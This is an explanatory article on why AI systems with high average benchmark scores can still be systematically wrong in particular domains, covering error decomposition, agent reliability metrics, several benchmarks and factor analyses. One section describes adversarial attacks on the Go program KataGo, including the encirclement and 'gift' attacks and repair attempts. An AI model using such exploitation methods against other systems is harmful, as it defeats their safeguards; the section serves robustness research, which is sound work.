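# Domain-specific reliability of AI systems that score well on average

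## What does it mean for an AI system to be reliable in a domain?

An AI system's reliability in a domain is the probability that it succeeds on a task from that domain, as such tasks arise in actual use. The idea matters most for large language models. These programs, trained on very large amounts of text, answer questions, write software and, as "agents", carry out jobs in many steps. People use the same model for tax questions, medical notes and travel bookings, while its developer typically advertises it with a few average scores. A model with a high average can still be wrong most of the time on one of those jobs, and wrong in the same way each time.

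A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for grading the answers. Each task is called an item, and a model's accuracy is the share of items it gets right. A domain is a set of tasks grouped by subject (organic chemistry), kind of input (photographs of handwritten forms) or mental demand (keeping track of many objects at once). Evaluators choose how broad to make a domain, and that choice affects the results. Domain accuracy is the share of a domain's items that the model gets right under stated background conditions. These conditions are everything about the test other than the model and the task, including the prompt, tools, token limit and grader. A model with high accuracy in some domains and low accuracy in others has an uneven profile, which the literature often calls "jagged".

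A system's accuracy in a domain is measured on particular test items, and users want to infer its reliability from that measurement. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes a similar distinction between benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. The two can differ widely when the test has few items from a domain. Stanford's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, treats a 200-item coding benchmark as one sample from all coding problems. If only ten of those items concern dates and a model gets eight right, a standard 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on date problems runs from about 44% to 97%.

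A reliability claim also needs a definition of failure and a description of the conditions it covers, as Pan, Hong and Xie argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026). They want evidence for the exact configuration in use, so changing a prompt or tool means retesting whatever the change affects. They count a model as reliable when it notices that it lacks the information and passes the question to a person, although a benchmark that accepts only the right answer would mark that response wrong.

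### What an average leaves open

Write $w_d$ for the share of a benchmark's items that fall in domain $d$, and $a_d$ for the model's accuracy there. Overall accuracy is the weighted sum

$$A = \sum_d w_d\, a_d, \qquad \sum_d w_d = 1.$$

With 20 equally weighted domains, a model that scores 98% in 19 of them and 20% in the last averages $(19 \times 0.98 + 0.20)/20 = 94.1\%$. A model that scores 94.1% in every domain has the same average, so the average alone can't distinguish the two.

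How bad can one domain be, given the average? The other domains together contribute at most $1 - w_d$, which they would do at perfect accuracy. So $A \le w_d a_d + (1 - w_d)$, and rearranging gives

$$a_d \ge 1 - \frac{1 - A}{w_d}.$$

Where the right-hand side is zero or negative, the average puts no floor under the domain at all.

| Overall accuracy | Floor for a domain with 1% of the items | 5% of the items | 10% of the items | 20% of the items |
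|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | none | none | none | 50% |
| 95% | none | none | 50% | 75% |
| 99% | none | 80% | 90% | 95% |

A model that averages 95% on a test could get every item wrong in a domain that makes up 5% of the test, or half the items wrong in a domain that makes up 10%. More generally, a model with average accuracy $A$ can be wrong more often than right in any domain whose share of the test is below $2(1 - A)$. At an average of 99%, that includes any domain with less than 2% of the items.

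The floor describes a worst case in which every error falls in one domain, and a simple mistake in a rule can produce it. For example, a program might count every year divisible by four as a leap year. In the Gregorian calendar, century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400, so over any 400 consecutive years the program errs on exactly three, all of them century years. Its overall accuracy is 397 out of 400, or 99.25%, but its accuracy on century years, which make up 1% of the test, is 25%, exactly the floor in the formula.

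Measured spreads within a benchmark are usually less extreme, though they can be wide. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) cites a 2024 breakdown of MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, in which scores by topic ran from 27% to 74% around an overall score of 54%. Those figures are out of date for current models. More recently, NIST fitted a statistical model to the results of 22 frontier models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and found that the chemistry questions were particularly difficult for them. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models, so human intuition may be a poor guide to which domains have a low $a_d$.

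The weights are also questionable, because they reflect the number of test items in each domain, and few users have that mix of tasks. If half of a user's questions fall in the weak domain of the 20-domain model and the rest are spread over the others, the user gets a right answer 59% of the time. That drops to 20% if all the questions fall in the weak domain. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), an excerpt from the institute's framework for managing AI risk, calls for test sets that represent the conditions of expected use, but says only that accuracy measurements "may include" a breakdown by segment.

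### Random and systematic error

Even two models with the same accuracy in the same domain can differ in whether a second attempt helps. Imagine that both get 60% of the items right. For one of them chance governs every answer, so that on each item each run is right with independent probability 0.6. Running it five times and going with the majority requires at least three right answers out of five, which happens with probability

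$$\binom{5}{3} 0.6^3\, 0.4^2 + \binom{5}{4} 0.6^4\, 0.4 + 0.6^5 \approx 0.68.$$

Voting over five runs raises the first model's accuracy from 60% to about 68%, and 25 runs would raise it to about 85%. The other model gets the same 60% of items right and the same 40% wrong on every run, so voting leaves its accuracy at 60% however many runs are used. This is systematic error, which recurs in the same direction on the same kind of task, so asking again does not remove it.

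One run per item cannot separate these cases. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model gets item $x$ right on a given run. For pass/fail results the total variance is $A(1-A)$, and it splits into two parts:

$$A(1-A) = \operatorname{Var}_x[p(x)] + \mathbb{E}_x[p(x)(1 - p(x))].$$

At 60% accuracy the total is 0.24 for both models. Pure chance puts all of it in the right-hand term, the inconsistency within items, and a fixed pattern of failure puts all of it in the differences between items. NIST reports a milder contrast of this kind from real tests. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on two tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, one made of word problems about small tables and the other of logical arguments to judge valid or invalid. On the table problems the models were more consistent on each single question and varied more from question to question; on the logic problems it was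 the other way round. (A question that defeats models every time may of course just be a faulty question.)

Voting can also lower accuracy. If a model is right on an item 20% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the rest of the time, a majority of five runs is right only about 6% of the time. If its wrong answers vary widely instead, the right answer may still be the most common, and choosing the most common answer over enough runs will find it. Whether an error is systematic therefore depends on which answer is most common across repeated runs, not on the failure rate alone.

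Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turn this distinction into a measurement. They split a model's error into squared bias, which is how far its average answer lies from the right one, and variance, which is the scatter of single answers around that average. In the squared-error version, with $y$ the right answer and $f$ the model's answer on one run, both written as probabilities over the options, and $\bar f$ the average over runs,

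$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - f \rVert^2 = \lVert y - \bar f \rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert f - \bar f \rVert^2.$$

Averaging $n$ independent answers divides the variance by $n$ but leaves $\bar f$, and therefore the bias, unchanged. The researchers tested this on 320 answers to every GPQA question from o4-mini, a 2025 OpenAI reasoning model. As they averaged up to 32 answers at a time, the variance fell as $1/n$ and the bias did not change.

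Hägele and colleagues' main finding is that variance made up a larger share of the error on questions that models reasoned about for longer, which also tended to be the harder ones. A model that scores poorly in a difficult domain may therefore be failing erratically, and only repeated runs can show whether it is. However, the study pools questions across whole benchmarks, so a small domain in which all the error was bias would barely affect its figures.

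### Consistency, robustness and calibration

"Reliability" has other meanings in this literature. In measurement science, it means repeatability. A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, an example from Stanford's chapter, is reliable in that sense but never accurate. Engineers use the word in a sense closer to the everyday one. The international standard that NIST quotes defines reliability as the ability to "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval" under given conditions.

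Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, doubt that the engineering definition carries over to AI agents as it stands, because nobody has settled what counts as a failure, which tasks an agent will meet or under what conditions it will work. (Keeping to one domain eases the problem of unknown tasks without removing it.) They use "reliability" for a profile of behaviour, which they deliberately define apart from accuracy. It has four dimensions:

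- Consistency is whether repeated runs of the same task end the same way. For a task with an observed success rate $\hat p$, the outcome score is $(2\hat p - 1)^2$, which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 for an even split. Further scores compare the agent's sequences of actions and its costs from run to run.
- Robustness is accuracy under disturbed conditions divided by accuracy under normal ones, capped at 1. The disturbances are rephrased instructions, failing tools and changed data formats.
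- Predictability covers calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the agent is right, and discrimination, which is whether the agent gives higher confidence to the tasks it gets right than to those it gets wrong.
- Safety is how rarely the agent breaks the rules it works under, and how little harm follows when it does.

An AI system can score very well on this profile even in a domain where it is systematically weak. An agent that fails the same 80% of a domain's tasks on every run has an outcome consistency of 1 there. If rephrasing the instructions changes none of the results, its prompt robustness is also 1. Good calibration over a whole test doesn't rule out a weak domain either. If the 20-domain model attached 94.1% confidence to every answer, its confidence would match its overall accuracy exactly, even though it would be right only 20% of the time in its weak domain.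 Its discrimination, however, would be no better than chance.

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as agents. The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with GPT-4 Turbo among the oldest and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the newest. The agents worked on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers kept only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted each task five times, with deliberate randomness switched off where the provider allowed it. In further runs, the researchers used five paraphrases of every instruction, made tools fail with probability 0.2, or changed the format of the data. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

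Accuracy rose steadily over those 24 months, while reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. In the project's public record, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent scores 16.7% on accuracy and 0.69 on overall reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the most accurate scores 80.0% and 0.85. Overall reliability is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness, and excludes safety. These two agents differ mostly in predictability (0.43 against 0.81) and very little in consistency (0.72 against 0.77). On outcome consistency alone, the agent with 16.7% accuracy scores 0.80 because it mostly fails the same tasks repeatedly, while an agent with 50.3% accuracy scores 0.55.

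How far reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on how the gap is measured. Between the least and the most accurate agent, the shortfall from perfect accuracy shrinks by about three quarters, from 83 points to 20, while the shortfall from perfect reliability shrinks by about half, from 0.31 to 0.15. Reliability therefore improves more slowly, but the improvement is still substantial. In *New Paper*, their plain-language account of an earlier round with 14 models, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the choice of dimensions is partly subjective and that slower progress could still be fast, since a straight-line projection would bring agents to full reliability in three years. They reject that projection because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before. The same account gives outcome consistency as 30% to 75%, but Princeton has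 since superseded those figures. The original formula gave a score of zero to every task on which the runs disagreed at all.

The study scores each benchmark as a whole, so it cannot establish that any agent performs poorly in a particular domain. Rabanser and colleagues prefer an agent that fails on a fixed, identifiable subset of tasks to an equally accurate one that fails unpredictably, because people can take over the tasks in that subset. This seems right, but the benefit depends largely on people knowing which tasks those are. If nobody has identified them, repeated runs will still agree on the wrong answers, and a user may well take that agreement as confirmation.

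### The claim in exact form

Anyone who says that a model is "reliable in most domains and systematically wrong in one" has to supply a list of domains and the background conditions. The list has to come before the results, since otherwise one could collect a model's failures from anywhere and call the collection a domain. The claim then has four parts:

1. In most of the listed domains, the probability that the model succeeds on a task as people meet it in use is above some stated high threshold, such as 95%.
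2. In one domain that probability is below 50%.
3. On most tasks in that domain, the answer that turns up most often over repeated runs is wrong.
4. The wrong answers share a direction, so that somebody who has seen several of them could predict the next.

The leap-year program meets all four if the list separates century years from other years. A model that gets a random 60% of a domain right meets neither the second nor the third. New York City's chatbot for businesses is a harder case. According to Rabanser and colleagues, ten journalists asked it the same question and received different answers, all incorrect. Voting would not have helped on that question, since no run produced the right answer, but the errors had no common content to predict. The example also covers only one question, not a domain.

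A single low score on a domain's items supports the second part of the claim for the tested conditions, but it doesn't establish the third or fourth. The claim also doesn't settle whether the model is capable of doing better with another prompt or other tools. Evidence can count against the third part even when the score is low. For example, if a model gets 40% of a domain's items right on single runs, but 90% when the most common of 25 answers is used, it is unreliable in that domain but not systematically wrong.

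## Do strong models still have domains in which they are usually wrong?

Strong AI systems still have weak domains, but for language models the published evidence usually shows only a low score. KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is the best-documented case of a system that far outplays people on average but is predictably wrong in one kind of situation. Some weaknesses that were plain in 2025 have since disappeared.

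A low score shows that a strong model is usually wrong in a domain only if it meets three conditions. The errors must recur in the same direction, even when someone rewords the task. The score must fall further below the model's average than chance could produce with so few items. The test items must also be sound, which depends both on correct reference answers and on how the benchmark's builders chose the items. Many builders throw out questions that current models already solve, which keeps a benchmark useful for longer but lowers every score, possibly by more in some domains than in others.

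### Office documents

*AGORA* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark published in June, compared models across eight professional domains. Each domain has its own archive of real workplace documents, which is far too long for a model to read through, and the archives hold 9,664 documents in total. To answer one of the 362 questions, a model has to find figures in several files, reconcile their units and dates, and compute a single number, which a program checks against the reference answer. The models worked through a harness, the software that passes a model's commands to a computer and returns the results. In the main test, the harness offered only a command line, with a limit of 200 turns and one hour per question.

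Accuracy by domain for the five strongest of the eight models, in per cent:

| Domain | Questions | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.1 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture and energy | 71 | 66 | 61 | 59 | 44 | 45 |
| Architecture and property | 29 | 69 | 59 | 59 | 55 | 41 |
| Business | 50 | 72 | 38 | 38 | 42 | 34 |
| Education and science | 49 | 59 | 49 | 35 | 39 | 47 |
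| Finance | 39 | 41 | 54 | 56 | 46 | 38 |
| Health | 34 | 65 | 53 | 50 | 50 | 44 |
| Law | 35 | 51 | 63 | 51 | 51 | 31 |
| Technology | 55 | 49 | 62 | 53 | 47 | 36 |
| Overall | 362 | 59 | 55 | 50 | 46 | 40 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro has the best overall score and leads in five domains, but ranks fourth on finance. GPT-5.5 is second overall but gets only 38% on business, where Gemini gets 72%. DeepSeek V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by nine points overall but beats it on business. Someone who chose a model by its overall score, shown in the bottom row, would often choose the wrong one for a particular job.

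These low scores may partly reflect chance. GPT-5.5's 38% is 19 right answers out of 50, with a 95% confidence interval from about 25% to 53%. Gemini's 41% on finance is 16 out of 39, with an interval from about 26% to 58%. Neither result rules out a true accuracy above one half. Each is also the lowest of eight scores, and the lowest of eight tends to look bad even when the true accuracies are all equal. A chi-squared test for any difference across the eight domains gives a p-value of about 0.2 for GPT-5.5 and about 0.04 for Gemini, so GPT-5.5's scores are consistent with equal accuracy in every domain. The gap between the two models on business is much harder to attribute to chance, since it is 34 points on the same 50 questions.

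The reference answers look sound. Guo and colleagues had graduate researchers work through 40 of the questions with a text editor and a search tool. They got 33 right, against 24 for Gemini on the same questions. They then went back over all 40 with the reference reasoning in hand and confirmed every answer. (That is a weaker check than an independent derivation would be.)

Question selection is a bigger problem for the domain comparison. Three models, including GPT-5.5, attempted every candidate question, and the researchers dropped those that all three solved. In a later audit, they sampled up to 24 dropped questions per domain. The sample contained 24 each from agriculture, architecture, business and education, six from finance, and none from health, law or technology, where the filter had removed nothing. The filter therefore made business harder relative to law. GPT-5.5 had solved all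 the dropped business questions, so restoring just the 24 sampled would raise its business accuracy from 38% to 58%. Gemini solved five of the six dropped finance questions, and restoring all six would raise its finance accuracy only from 41% to 47%.

GPT-5.5's business score also depends heavily on the harness. On a subset with 13 business questions, it got five right with the bare command line, seven with the OpenClaw harness and ten with the OpenHands harness. Thirteen questions are very few, but running out of turns, time or memory could plausibly explain the difference. In the main test, this happened to GPT-5.5 on about a quarter of all questions, which made up more than half of the questions it failed.

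I would therefore not count business as a domain in which GPT-5.5 is systematically wrong.

Gemini's finance score is a better candidate, but the main test gave each model one attempt per question, so it cannot show whether the same errors would recur. One question shows how errors could share a direction. The right answer was a growth rate of 51%, but some models answered 151% because they multiplied the growth factor by 100 without first subtracting 1. The same mistake across many finance questions would be systematic error. Google and OpenAI have released successors to both models since June, and the table does not cover those successors.

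### Other uneven scores

Scores vary even more in web research. *DEEPWEB-BENCH* (Xie, Shi et al., 2026) tested nine models on 100 research tasks, each on a different industry. In each task, the model had to use public sources to answer the same eight questions about each of eight companies or similar entities. GPT-5.5 had the highest average score, 33%, but its scores on individual tasks ranged from 17% to 92%.

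These figures don't fit the pattern of a high average with a weak domain, because the average is low. GPT-5.5 scored 38% on cells that only require finding a published number and between 32% and 34% on the three harder kinds of cell, so the outlier is the kind it did best on. The grading also gives half and quarter marks, so a score of 33% doesn't mean it got 33% of the cells right. The most common error among the strong models was an unfinished calculation, which accounted for 31% of their errors. This type of failure recurs, but knowing about it wouldn't let someone predict the wrong number.

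A model's performance can vary across domains without the model making errors. In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) counted how many distinct, coherent ideas a model could produce for each of 155 open-ended scientific questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well in condensed matter physics and less well in nanoscience, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet was strongest in neuroscience and weaker in fundamental physics. Both models date from 2025. A lower score on this measure means that the model produced fewer valid ideas, so there is no wrong answer that could recur.

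Tests with altered wording come closer to showing that a model's errors are systematic. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a study in which Apple researchers added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but a model that subtracts the smaller kiwis gets 185. Anyone who had seen this mistake a few times could predict the next one. Every model in the study did substantially worse on the altered problems.

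Mitchell argues that such failures "have not gone away as these systems have progressed". But the kiwi result is from 2025, and a large drop in accuracy can still leave a model right most of the time. Finding out whether the models of late 2026 make this mistake would require a new test.

### KataGo and the encirclement attack

KataGo, an open-source Go program created by David Wu, is much stronger than any human player. When Shin Jinseo, the world's top professional, played it in 2026, the organisers gave him a two-stone head start and extra time to make the chances roughly equal (Go Magic, *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo*, 2026).

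In *Adversarial policies in Go*, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a program to beat the Go program KataGo. It won 97.3% of games, even though KataGo was examining 4,096 positions per move and about 64 are enough for superhuman play. A Go player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. To win, the attacker lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, and meanwhile surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo fails to defend the ring in time and loses all of it, which usually decides the game.

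People can do it too. *Human games*, from the same project, describes how Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, beat the strongest bot then available on a public Go server in 14 out of 15 games. In the other game he also captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. A top human player with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

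This case meets the standard much better than the language-model results do. The rules of Go settle who won, so the grading is not in doubt. The error recurs across games, opponents and board positions, and the program always overrates the safety of a ring. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, five other superhuman programs share the weakness (ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt).

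The attacker trained against KataGo until it won, so its 97.3% win rate is a worst-case figure, not the share of ring positions that KataGo misjudges. The problem hardly affects KataGo's results in ordinary games, where the domain's weight in the average is close to zero, but an opponent who knows about the weakness can raise that weight to nearly one.

KataGo's developers have tried to repair the weakness since December 2022 by including games that start from ring positions in its training. These made up 0.08% of all practice games at first and later a few tenths of a per cent. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested the repaired networks against newly trained attackers. They also tried a more intensive repair, in which attacker and defender took turns learning from each other for nine rounds.

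| KataGo network | Attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before any repair | Original encirclement | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Retrained encirclement | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Retrained encirclement | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Retrained encirclement | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Encirclement with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
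| After nine rounds of repair | Retrained encirclement | 65,536 | 42% |

The repaired networks learned to beat the attackers they had trained against, but they failed again when the shape of the ring changed slightly. Human players find the variants about equally easy to handle. The attackers also needed little computing power; the one that won 42% used about a quarter as much as had gone into the defender. In the "gift" attack in the table, which is a different method, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid it. More search helps, as the two encirclement results for December 2023 show, but it does not remove the error.

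For their third repair, Tseng and colleagues changed the type of neural network. KataGo used a convolutional network at the time, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, so a ring that spans the board might be too large for it. They trained a program that used a transformer, the design behind language models, but encirclement beat that too. Ju, Wu and colleagues, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had more success with a network that alternates the two designs, which cut the attack's success rate from 70% to 24%. But they measured this on 24 games from the original attack, and judging by KataGo's history, a retrained attacker would probably do better.

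KataGo's *Extra Networks* page mentions fixes for blind spots in the official networks throughout 2025, and Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* includes circular groups among the things that Go programs still find difficult. In 2026 KataGo moved to transformer networks. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports that they misread complicated fights less often, which is encouraging but doesn't test encirclement. Tseng and colleagues' win rates stop at the May 2024 network, so they don't show how the current one would fare.

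### Weak domains that closed

The original encirclement attacker won 97% of its games in 2022 but none against the repaired networks that Tseng and colleagues tested. That particular weakness therefore lasted about a year, although the wider one remained. Another known weakness of Go programs has narrowed. Programs of this type have often misread "ladders", zigzag chases across the whole board that human players learn early. Ju and colleagues' mixed network judged 80% of ladders correctly, compared with 59% for a purely convolutional one.

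The best-documented case of a closing gap among language models is in recalling specialist facts without web search or other tools. For *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to turn authoritative sources into 6,000 short questions on 42 topics, from law and medicine to software. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The instructions told each model that admitting ignorance was better than answering wrongly.

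In November 2025, none of the 36 models answered more than 39% of the questions correctly. GPT-5, one of two models that scored 39%, gave wrong answers to about half of all the questions. The difficulty was again partly deliberate, since the builders had tried the questions on leading models and kept the set hard.

Were these errors systematic? Jackson and colleagues ran a sample of models ten times each, and the net score (right answers minus wrong ones, as a fraction of all questions) varied with a standard deviation below 0.005. Suppose that a model with GPT-5's results, 39% right and 49% wrong, drew its result on each question afresh every time. The standard deviation would then be

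$$\sqrt{\frac{0.39 + 0.49 - (0.39 - 0.49)^2}{6000}} \approx 0.012.$$

The variance is the square of this, so inconsistency between runs on the same question can explain at most about a sixth of the total variation for such a model. The model must have failed mostly the same questions on every run, and voting over repeated runs would have helped little. This supports the claim that errors recur on the same questions, but not that the wrong answers are the same, because a model could invent a different wrong date each time.

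A year later, the results had changed. The table shows the most accurate model at successive points in time, first on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard and then on its revised version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The shares of wrong answers are approximate and are calculated from the published scores.

| Most accurate model | Right | Net score | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of questions it did not get right | Source |
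|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | −10 | 49% | 81% | Jackson and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 20 | 37% | 86% | Artificial Analysis |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 43 | 22% | 63% | Artificial Analysis |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 43 | 24% | 73% | Artificial Analysis |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (v1.1) | 79% | 67 | 12% | 57% | Artificial Analysis |

Accuracy doubled in about twelve months, and the table probably understates the gain because version 1.1, from October 2026, leaves out questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on it than on the original. After the benchmark came out, even the best model failed most of the questions for only a very short time. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in the same month as the benchmark, scores 56% on the original version.

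Models have improved much less at admitting ignorance. When Claude Fable 5.2 does not have the right answer, it still gives a wrong one more than half the time. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported a rate of 48% for Claude 4.1 Opus, the model with the best net score at the launch. Two configurations of Gemini 4 have lowered the rate to 4%, so the problem can evidently be fixed.

The gains may also be uneven by subject. At the launch, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. But Artificial Analysis colours its domain chart from the best to the worst model within each domain, so the chart can show which model is best at law but not whether that model is worse at law than at medicine. A model that averages 79% could score zero in a domain that makes up 21% of the questions or less, so Claude Fable 5.2 could in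 principle still be wrong most of the time on several of the 42 topics.

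## If benchmark scores rise together, how can one domain lag behind?

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others. The pattern is so strong that a single number per model, called a general factor, accounts for most of the differences between models' scores. If one underlying ability produces all these scores, a model with a lot of it should be strong in every domain, and an apparent weakness in one domain is probably the result of a small sample or a faulty test.

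The best support for this objection is that a model's scores on some benchmarks can be used to predict its scores on others. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, hid half of each model's scores and estimated them from the rest, with a median error of 4.6 points. The estimates were not significantly less accurate when they removed every other benchmark in the same category, so that a maths score, for example, had to be predicted without any other maths test. This would be unlikely if performance in each domain varied independently.

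But a general factor describes how models differ from one another. Whether a model is usually wrong in a domain depends on its absolute score there, and the calculation of the general factor discards absolute scores at the first step.

### What a general factor is

A correlation is a number from −1 to 1. It is high when models that are above average on one benchmark are also above average on another. For models $m$ with scores $x_m$ and $y_m$,

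$$r = \frac{\sum_m (x_m-\bar x)(y_m-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_m (x_m-\bar x)^2\,\sum_m (y_m-\bar y)^2}}.$$

A rank correlation applies the same formula to the models' ranks, so it equals 1 whenever two benchmarks put the models in the same order.

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most from model to model, called the first principal component, then the weighted sum that captures the most remaining variance, and so on. Some components are just noise, so analysts often use parallel analysis, which keeps a component only if it explains more variance than those in random data of the same shape.

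Factor analysis starts from an assumption about where the scores come from. With one factor, the assumption is

$$z_{mb} = \lambda_b\, g_m + u_{mb},$$

where $z_{mb}$ is model $m$'s score on benchmark $b$, in standard deviations above or below the average for that benchmark. The model's general factor is $g_m$, and the loading $\lambda_b$ is how strongly the benchmark depends on it. Everything else, including skills that only this benchmark needs and plain noise, goes into $u_{mb}$. The squared loading is the share of the benchmark's variance that the factor accounts for.

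The psychologist Charles Spearman introduced the idea in 1904, after noticing that people's scores on very different mental tests all correlate positively. He called the common factor *g*. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes two meanings of the term. Psychometric *g* is the statistical pattern, while psychological *g* is a single capacity that causes it. The pattern can exist without the capacity, for instance if each test draws on many small abilities and different tests share some of them. The correlations therefore don't establish the single cause that the objection depends on.

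### How closely the scores move together

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, computed rank correlations between benchmarks that had at least five models in common. The median was 0.68 for benchmarks from different categories and 0.79 for benchmarks from the same category. (Epoch AI's write-up also gives these two figures the other way round, and gives the number of benchmarks as both 15 and 17. Only the order used here fits its statement that correlations are nearly as high across categories as within them.)

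Scores on different subjects within a single exam can correlate even more closely. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, compared 4,272 models on 56 subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers subjects from marketing to abstract algebra. Correlations between subjects ranged from 0.489 to 0.991, with a median of 0.916. The sample is less varied than its size suggests, since about 98% of the models are community-made variants, mostly of a few base models. Half of those with a recorded size have around 7 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards.

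Other researchers have measured how much of the variance in scores one dimension explains. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham analysed benchmarks created since 2023, filling in missing scores from similar entries. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) and *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) both used scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, so their results are not independent. Zeng and Papailiopoulos had scores for only 23% of their model-benchmark pairs, and they measured the variance on small blocks of data with no missing scores.

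| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Variance on the first dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnham | those with at least 8 scores | created since 2023 | about half |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96, counting each effort setting separately | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 42 | 4 | 90% |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 11 | 7 | 78% |

For human mental tests, the usual share is 40% to 60%, according to Krakauer.

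These percentages add less to the correlations than they seem to. If every pair among $K$ benchmarks has the same positive correlation $r$, the first component's share of the variance is exactly

$$\frac{1 + (K-1)\,r}{K}.$$

The average correlation among Zhu's 12 benchmarks is 0.79. For that correlation, the formula gives 81%, close to the measured 79%. That one dimension holds 79% of the variance is therefore mostly another way of saying that the benchmarks correlate at about 0.79.

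### Rising together at different levels

Calculating a correlation between benchmarks involves subtracting each benchmark's average score, which is where a weakness shared by all the models would show up. Suppose three models score 60%, 70% and 80% in one domain and 10%, 15% and 20% in another. The correlation between the domains is 1, and a single factor accounts for all the variance, even though all three models are wrong at least 80% of the time in the second domain.

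The MMLU data contain a milder version of this. More than half of the models answered each marketing question correctly, but most questions in high-school mathematics and abstract algebra were answered incorrectly by more than half of them. Performance across subjects was still strongly correlated.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which condenses many benchmarks into one number per model, takes levels into account explicitly. It uses item response theory, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes as a way to compare students who sat exams of different difficulty. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the framework on 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They predict a model's score from its capability $C_m$, the benchmark's difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$:

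$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}.$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model two units above one benchmark's difficulty and two units below another's scores 88% on the first and 12% on the second. This equation includes only one kind of ability, so it could fit uneven scores like these perfectly without a second factor.

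The same applies to the predictions that seemed to support the objection. Zeng and Papailiopoulos estimate a separate offset for each benchmark from other models' scores on it. If all models score about 20% on a benchmark, the method will predict about 20% for the next model and will probably be right. That accuracy would be evidence that the weakness is widespread.

A total weakness that every model shares does not show up in the analysis. When every model scores 5% on a benchmark, the scores have no variance and the correlation formula divides zero by zero. The ADeLe Team, a group of researchers who rate tasks by the abilities they demand, states more generally that a capability will not appear as a factor if most models of a generation lack it or if most of them share it. Five other superhuman Go programs have the same encirclement weakness as KataGo, so comparing such programs with one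 another would not have exposed it.

### Old and new models in one sample

High correlations also depend on which models are in the sample. Height and vocabulary correlate strongly among children aged five to sixteen, but hardly at all among ten-year-olds. Epoch AI notes that one of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

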